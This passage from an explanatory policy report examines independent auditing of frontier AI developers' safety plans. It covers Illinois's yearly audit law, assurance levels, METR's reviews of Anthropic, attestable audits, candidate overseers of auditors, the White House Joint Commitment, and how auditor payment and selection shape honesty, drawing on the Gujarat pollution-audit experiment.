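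When the review is over, the company decides how much to disclose, from nothing to a detailed report with its planned corrections. It can also give governments or large customers more than it gives the public. It then has to decide whether bad findings will delay any of its actions. The paper suggests that the company define in advance which failures would delay which actions, such as a release. But the company would also choose which findings to accept, so if it wanted to release a model, it could avoid the delay by rejecting the findings that would cause it.

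The timing of reviews affects how companies and their staff behave. A company that can choose when to be reviewed may wait until its records look good. Staff who know the date of a yearly review may follow the rules more carefully just before it. If a new release triggers the review, that extra care comes when the risk is highest, but companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a launch.

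### Less and more demanding reviews

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, and a company can mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | The same, with an evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
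| Method | Grade the promises as written | A few controls for the main promises | Detailed controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Private disclosure | None | A summary for key customers, industry bodies and government | Detailed results for the same groups |
| Effect of a failure | No delay | Delay until a few key areas comply | Delay until a broader set of key areas complies |
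| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review is cheap and reveals few of the developer's secrets, and Homewood and colleagues accept it as a reasonable first attempt. But it would probably have missed all five unapproved filter changes, because an organisation chart shows only that someone was responsible for approving them. News that a review had taken place might also reassure the public more than it should. The middle package is the least demanding one that could catch an ordinary breach, and Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could already manage it.

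Paying for a review is justified partly by research from other fields, which has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior management. And because some developers base their own limits on what competitors do, evidence that a competitor keeps its promises could reduce the pressure to cut corners.

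Reviewers may be too lenient with a client they hope to keep, especially if they also sell it other services. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because a successful release would raise the value of their shares. The company also faces a legal risk, since a review showing that it knew about a danger and did nothing could later serve as evidence of negligence. Private interviews, anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection would help with employees' fears, but the company would still have a reason to prefer a reviewer who writes less down.

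### Promises that are hard to break

Even a comprehensive review of a developer's emails and logs cannot find a breach of a promise that no action could break. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's abilities and safeguards. The company complied with this statement whether or not it consulted any experts.

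Small changes in wording make a large difference to what a reviewer can do. The second and third promises below are invented.

| Promise | What would break it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We may consult outside experts before a release" | Nothing | Nothing |
| "We will consider consulting outside experts before a release" | Nobody considers it | One line in the minutes |
| "If a model scores within ten points of a threshold, we will consult two outside experts at least 14 days before deciding on release" | Consulting one expert, or consulting the second a week before the decision | The score, the date of the decision and the correspondence |

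Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with conditional promises like the last one. A company may have good reason to resist, since it cannot foresee every case and may not yet know which experts it will need. It also has a legal reason to resist if breaking its plan can lead to a fine. The paper suggests that reviewers, who cannot rewrite the plan, list the promises that were too vague to check.

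That list would prevent a misleading total. Without it, a developer with 40 promises, 15 of them optional, could announce that an independent reviewer had found it compliant with all 40. It would be more honest to report 25 promises that the developer could have broken and 15 that it couldn't. Readers comparing two developers could then see that one had kept 25 promises out of 25 and the other, with a stricter plan, 36 out of 38.

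### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. For example, a company that already had a frontier model and first passed $500 million in revenue in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, so its duty would begin around 1 April. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

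The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires developers to write, publish and follow a plan, publish reports on new models, send the state summaries of internal risks, and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report critical incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine incidents mainly through the plan, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

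The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw.

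The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". A company that finished a round of tests three days late would probably have substantially complied, and the delay might not be worth reporting. Skipping a round looks like a material deviation, but an auditor could conclude that a company which did everything else had substantially complied. Two auditors could easily disagree about a company that skipped two rounds. The description of deviations will therefore be more useful than the overall verdict for comparing companies.

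The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including full versions of documents it has published with redactions. It can require the auditor to read material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These protections make sense for model weights or security plans, but an auditor who could take no notes would find it hard to show later how the evidence supported the findings.

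Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still selects and pays the auditor, however. The auditor needs experience working with people with technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists, much as Homewood and colleagues suggest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Either can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The audit provisions therefore give the state no clear right to the full text. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain it sometimes, though, because they exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records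 requests. The developer must keep a full copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

Illinois will make more information public than even the paper's comprehensive review, which publishes only a summary. But its consequences for a bad audit are weaker. The developer does not have to delay anything, though the Attorney General could use the evidence it publishes to seek a fine. How much evidence is published depends on what the developer redacts.

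### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two developers can both announce that they passed an audit even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent three months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. A level describes how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, so a company could still do badly in a high-level audit.

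| Level | Access and scope | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Much of what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
| 2 | More non-public information, with risks assessed across the company | Less of what the company states | The near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
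| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Nothing important that rests on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

Depending on its level, access could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews.

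The promise about filter changes shows how the levels might differ in practice. At level 1, an auditor might test the current filter and read a list of approvals the company had prepared, trusting that the list was complete. At level 2, the auditor might draw a sample directly from the company's records and interview the engineers, but would still trust that the records were genuine. At level 4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had altered the records and that the company was not running another copy of the model without the filter. This is much harder because the company owns the computers that hold the evidence.

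Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend audit levels at which a determined company could still deceive the auditors. This is reasonable as a start, since most failures to follow a plan probably result from haste or confusion, and a level 2 audit could find many of those. But audits at these levels would be a poor basis for a decision that depended on a company having no secret project, such as another developer's promise to pause if its competitors did.

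The levels also help classify the assessments that developers already commission. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes three functions for outside assessors in its technical report on third-party assessments. Confirmation means checking a developer's evaluation or its claim about an ability or safeguard. Robustness means adding an independent method, so that the conclusion does not depend on the developer's own approach. Supplementation means adding expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of virology. Developers can use all three to assess both a model's abilities and its safeguards.

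All three concern the model and its protections. An outsider could confirm every test result in a report without learning whether the company had skipped a test or overruled its safety officer. The Forum also recommends assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when they are appropriate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and set their own criteria. They and the Forum disagree partly about who decides what the outsider examines. A company that chooses the questions can avoid awkward ones without restricting access to anything.

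### METR's work at Anthropic

METR examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different access each time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the breadth of its questions. Anthropic's report also drew heavily on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

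In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a lighter assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

The November work was far more thorough. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied employee surveys and internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems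 or its unreleased models. The work resembles a level 2 audit in scope, but METR still had to trust much of the data Anthropic supplied.

METR wanted to know how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, rather than to check the company's promises one by one. This matters for adherence because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such acceleration. If the company misjudges whether it has reached the threshold, it can follow every procedure in the plan and still apply the wrong protections.

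METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index of benchmark results, gave a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

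Most readers cannot check for themselves whether a developer follows its plan. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a report that looks complete, because readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

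On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

Part of the disagreement was about how Anthropic described its uncertainty. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that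 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. The uncertainty was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its staff believed. Only an outsider with access to the private version could have noticed the discrepancy.

Whether the company has reached the limit also depends on which quantity has to double. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's estimated speed-up, it contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. A reviewer could therefore place the company above or below a limit of two without making a mistake.

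On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The announcement therefore does not establish whether the July models had met the threshold. It came five days after METR's review, but the timing alone does not show that METR prompted it.

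Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes, which might encourage evaluators to be lenient. METR's criticisms in May and November are some evidence that it did not hold back, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a company that never invites evaluators.

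### Checking without disclosure

Anthropic's reason for its redactions is plausible. Details of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, and so worsen the risk that METR was assessing. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for this reason or to hide something embarrassing. An auditor who sees the full evidence can report whether each redaction was justified.

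Some information may be too sensitive to share with the whole audit team. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and give the team a summary. With the second method, the auditor needs a way to check that the company has not influenced the summary.

For tests of a model, an attestable audit could keep secrets on both sides. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The audit would work as follows:

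1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, the weights and the questions. Changing any of them would change its fingerprint.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed certificate that contains the fingerprints.
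5. Anyone can check the signature with a key that the chip's manufacturer has published.

The developer never sees the questions, so a regulator could use the same ones for every developer without giving any of them a chance to train on the answers. The auditor does not see the model's weights.

The certificate identifies the weights that were tested, but the developer could run different weights for its customers or its own staff. Ruling that out would require the live system to produce a matching fingerprint too. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly sealed processors. Homewood and colleagues thought that letting reviewers examine model weights safely would need further technical progress.

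Much of a compliance review is about people, and technology helps less with that part. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its approval log every day without revealing the log. A reviewer who read the log a year later could recompute the fingerprints and see whether anyone had changed an old entry. But this check would not catch an entry that was false from the start. It also can't show whether the officer who gave an approval felt free to refuse, so the reviewer still has to talk to people.

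### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, the software around them and the ways people use them. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them is no longer met. A finding about a filter, for example, might hold only for a certain model, filter version and set of tools.

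Strict conditions for keeping a finding valid would make some findings nearly useless. If a developer changed its filter 50 times a year, a finding that lapsed with every change would last about a week. Findings would last longer if small changes didn't count, but somebody would have to decide which changes were small, and the developer would usually know about a change before anyone else did.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture, which change slowly, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily, such as a model's settings and its behaviour in use. This is more practical than repeating a full audit after every change, but continuous monitoring requires a permanent connection to the company's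 systems, which creates security risks.

A developer's models can improve considerably before a review of them is published. METR's November review assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out 16 weeks later. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it previously made in about seven months. The review was still useful for judging how candid the August report had been, but it provided little evidence about the risk from the models Anthropic had by November.

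The findings of the Illinois audits will be even older. An auditor who examined all of 2028 and finished in March 2029 would report on some practices from more than a year earlier, possibly under a version of the plan that the developer had since replaced. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not require findings to carry an expiry date. An auditor could include one anyway, and could state which version of the plan and which models each finding covers.

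## Who writes the standards and approves the auditors

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard. If the company writes the standard, the auditor can report only whether the company kept its own promises, and a company that promises little will pass easily. If the company can also hire any auditor it likes, it can look for one who interprets those promises generously. Illinois's yearly audit has both weaknesses, because most of the standard comes from the developer's own plan and no public body approves the auditor.

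An outside standard also makes auditors' work comparable, because it can fix how many records they check and which failures count.

Approving auditors is a separate safeguard from writing the standards. Somebody has to check that auditors have the necessary skills and no stake in the result, and be able to stop bad ones from working. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut. A client that only wants a certificate has reason to prefer a careless audit, because a careful one costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing.

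### Four possible overseers

A government agency can compel companies to cooperate and can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. But it depends on politicians for its powers and budget. The federal programme for securing chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and inspections stopped. An agency can also keep its standards secret. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but has kept it secret from the public.

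Standards bodies publish standards agreed by consensus, which takes years among many countries and companies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but leaves the auditing to private firms, which issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies approve those firms. In 2023, ISO and its sister body for electrical standards published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The certificate covers how a company organises its work on AI, not whether any particular model is safe.

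An industry consortium has the expertise and can start without a new law, but it needs a way to make its members comply. The payment card companies can make shops follow their security standard because a shop that cannot take cards loses sales. The Frontier Model Forum has nothing comparable to withhold from a developer that leaves.

The fourth candidate is a private body under public supervision. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Board registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers must fund the Board through a fee, so it does not need to please any of them.

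An AI version could pay salaries closer to the industry's than a government agency can. However, accountants already had detailed standards in 2002, while an AI board would have to write most of its own. Supervision also does not guarantee good audits, though inspections can show investors how often audits fall short. The Board's staff reported in 2024 that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in the 2023 cycle, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

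### RAND's study of security regimes

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) looked for lessons in seven American regimes for enforcing security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They also interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

The researchers found that a regime needs a body with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties it can impose or benefits it can withdraw. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. They then designed four models of such a regime for AI.

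| Model | Who runs it | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspectors, including government teams that try to break in | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal procurement officials | Third-party assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
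| Industry certification | A consortium | Third-party assessors | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common checker | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. They expect a government regime to set the strictest standards because it would be mandatory for every developer of high-risk models. They think only such a regime is likely to produce defences against hostile states. A voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild enough to attract members, though developers might be more sincere about following rules they helped to write.

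Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who expects catastrophic harm has reason to accept the drawbacks of the government model, while someone with a more measured view might prefer an industry scheme. That is sensible, but the people choosing may not know which view is right, and an inspectorate takes longer to set up than to abolish.

RAND's study has two limits as a guide to auditing safety plans. First, it concerns security, such as preventing the theft of model weights. Inspectors have decades of practice in security, but nobody has comparable experience in judging whether a plan would prevent a loss of control. Second, none of the study's four models matches the accounting board. The nearest is the industry consortium, but RAND's version has no public supervisor to reject a weak standard.

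### What an audit depends on

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would write standards for technical assessments and certify the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology went through the blueprint clause by clause to see what each part would need to work.

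The yearly audit needs a common standard and a supply of qualified auditors, and neither exists yet. The standard needs agreed ways to measure the risks and a definition of "severe risk", a term the blueprint uses in several places without defining. Definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

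For public reports to be comparable, somebody also has to decide what each must contain and in how much detail, how often it appears, where the company files it, and who rules on disputed redactions. The Institute recommends that the regulator receive an unredacted copy, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its plan will not notice that its public report is incomplete. It considers standardised reporting the easiest part of the blueprint to build, since the existing plans and the Californian and European rules offer models to copy. A government that wanted to move quickly could therefore standardise the reports first and add audits once auditors were available.

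The Institute is most concerned about who designs the measurements. CAISI would formally write the methods for tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research, but it would rely on the developers' help and data. Whoever defines the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. For example, whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold for this speedup depended partly on which quantity had to double. If the industry shaped that definition, it would influence the outcome more than any auditor would.

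Some industry involvement is unavoidable, because much of the expertise is inside the companies. To address this, the Institute proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. It also wants changes to binding rules to go through public consultation. Consultation would slow the regulator down but let outsiders see which changes the companies had asked for.

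### State laws on auditors

Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. The group contributed to the Illinois and California bills, so it is not neutral. In California, SB 813 has the Government Operations Agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

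| Law | Does it require audits? | Does it provide a standard? | Does it control who may audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Mostly the developer's own plan | Rules on independence and experience, but no approval |
| California SB 813 | No | Working groups will develop one | Working groups will develop procedures |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | Unregistered people and firms may not offer or carry out AI audits |
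| Virginia HB 797 | No | No | A legislative commission will recommend a licensing law |

Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. California has begun to control who can work as an auditor, though it has no audit requirement of its own. The combination may still work, because auditors hired to meet the Illinois rule would often examine companies based in California and might well need to register there. But registration is weaker than approval. It lets the state identify auditors and remove them from the register, but it shows that they are competent only if the state tests them before registering them.

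SB 813 was much bolder in its original 2025 form. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone sued it for harm. That would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to seek out the most lenient certifier, much as New Zealand's builders could choose between a council and a private firm.

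Virginia is at an earlier stage, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. In California, another proposal, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), was still a bill in December 2026.

### The dispute over federal licences

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require organisations that assess developers' plans to hold a federal licence, while a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would not. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

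There are reasonable arguments against licences. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a slow or fussy licensing office could keep out the small nonprofits that have done much of the best work. METR needed no one's permission for its critical reviews of Anthropic. An administration could also refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

But METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, and a law requiring evaluations would attract firms that do. If those firms needed no licence, they would have only their reputations to lose, and most readers cannot see enough of the evidence to judge whether those reputations are deserved. Congress could meet part of the objection by requiring a licence only for evaluations that count towards a legal duty. METR could then keep publishing other evaluations without one.

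Licences would also matter more under a law that gave regulators little power to stop a release. In June, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the leaked draft, the government would instead have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would need an evaluator whose evidence could withstand cross-examination. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

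In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed independent verification in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The committee found that definitions of harm and acceptable risk were missing. A verifier would need these first, because without them it could not fail a developer for taking too much risk.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

The Trump administration has asked companies for audits instead of requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. Under it, each company would adopt internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to study the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI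 development*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety plans, did not sign.

The accord's formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord's text does say that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

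The original document had no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
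| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. An auditor hired early can point out that a proposed standard is too vague to check, but one who helps write a standard is badly placed to criticise it later. Because the standards are internal, there may also be six different ones.

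Even the auditor's job is unclear. In the September text, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much larger task. Assessing controls might involve a few weeks of reviewing procedures, while monitoring model safety would require continuing access to the models.

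The published commitments do not define auditor independence or specify what access an auditor gets or whether anyone outside the company will see its report. Stan points out that they also set no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with its existing accounting firm on 31 December, then receive nothing further from the firm for a year.

The task force could settle many of these points without new legislation. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used to head the SEC, so he has experience overseeing a body that supervises auditors. The task force could publish a minimum scope for the audits and ask for a copy of every report. Companies would face no fine for refusing, but they would be under some pressure to comply because the request would come from the president's officials.

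Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it leaves questions open. Critics focused more on its lack of penalties. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

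The record of an earlier set of promises gives both sides some support. Companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, so some may have done more than they disclosed. An outside auditor could have checked whether they had, which is an argument for the new accord if its auditors' findings become public.

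### When the audited company pays

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor under the Illinois law, OpenAI's blueprint and, on the most natural reading, the Joint Commitment. Such an auditor can be lenient without being corrupt, by giving the client the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the pressure on auditors can be. An auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years, which makes the client worth $10 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, writing an honest one costs the auditor $3 million on average.

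A regulator can discourage leniency by redoing some of the audits and banning auditors it catches being lenient. If a ban costs an auditor $20 million in lost business and a recheck always detects leniency, then rechecking one audit in five makes leniency cost $4 million on average, which is more than the auditor gains from it. Rechecking only one in ten lowers the average cost to $2 million, which is less than the auditor gains.

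Rotation, one of the standard fixes the Institute for Security and Technology mentions, reduces the income an auditor risks by being honest. An auditor that must hand over the client after one more year has only $2 million at stake, so honesty costs it $600,000. If someone other than the developer selects the auditor, the auditor should not lose the client over a critical report.

### The Gujarat experiment

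*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested several of these remedies together on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

They worked with the regulator and 473 plants. A random 233 of these came under new rules, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

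1. The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent engineers returned to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers rather than making measurement errors.

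Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

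This is unusually strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report. It is much weaker evidence about which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. A government that copied only the central fund, without the repeat measurements, might not get the same result.

AI audits also differ from pollution audits in ways that affect each part of the package. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI audit work could be checked in a similar way, by having a second team rerun a test on the same model or draw a new sample of filter approvals from a company's records. But if the first auditor found a safety case convincing and the second disagreed, the regulator could not tell from the disagreement alone that the first had been lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be risky,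 because they might learn to predict the second team's opinion instead of forming their own.

Random assignment works best with many auditors and many firms. If a regulator drew one of three approved auditors at random for each developer every year, a developer would get the same auditor again one year in three. With only six developers, an auditor would have about two clients a year and would know it would probably audit each of them again. A random draw could also send virologists to examine a company whose main danger was cyberattacks. The regulator could draw only from auditors with the right skills, but that would make the pool even smaller.

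Central payment transfers most easily. A levy of 0.4% of revenue would raise the $2 million fee in the example above from a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that needs a plan under the state laws. Larger companies could pay the same fee with a smaller share of their revenue. The regulator could collect the money, choose the auditor and receive the report directly without any scientific advances. Developers could fairly object that opening their systems to a firm they had not chosen would be a security risk. They could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest or security concern, with the regulator deciding whether the reason is valid.

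### Whether there are enough good auditors

Many of these proposals depend on AI auditors, but that profession hardly exists. The Institute for Security and Technology finds no meaningful pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI, and the blueprint calls for CAISI to help create one through grants and certification. If governments required audits now, companies might have to hire whoever was available.

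The Institute replies that there are few developers too. The government uses private assessors to check cloud computing suppliers because there are too many for officials to inspect. The Institute counts only about five frontier developers, so it argues that officials could do the audits themselves. They would have no client to please and would already be close to the classified information.

METR's November review of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks to examine essentially one question, which gives a rough idea of the staff required. If a full audit took ten times as much work, it would need about six people for a year. Auditing all six signatories of the Joint Commitment would then take 36 people, as many as the European Commission's model evaluation unit had in the summer of 2026. The multiple of ten is a guess, but even doubling it would mean about 72 people, the size of a small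 agency. The workload would grow if there were more developers or if every new model needed its own audit, and the Institute accepts that a mixture of public and private auditors might then make sense.

Finding skilled staff is harder than finding enough staff. The Institute notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks the main constraint with that budget would be the cost of experts whom AI companies also want to hire. People who have worked at a frontier developer know where to look for problems, but they may own its shares or hope to return. The Institute recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before officials can move to a company they have assessed. A long waiting period would put off some candidates, so the agency would have to pay them more or shorten the wait.

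The mixed teams that Homewood and colleagues suggest would let accountants check dates and approvals while scarce specialists judge the tests. A regulator could also start with adherence audits, which need fewer rare skills, while it trains people to judge adequacy.

Finally, developers fear that a slow assessor will hold up a release. OpenAI's blueprint would therefore let a company deploy its model without penalty if CAISI misses a deadline. CAISI could not block the release even if it finished its evaluation. The Institute objects that the missed-deadline rule would make the requirement weakest when the agency was most overloaded. It suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission.

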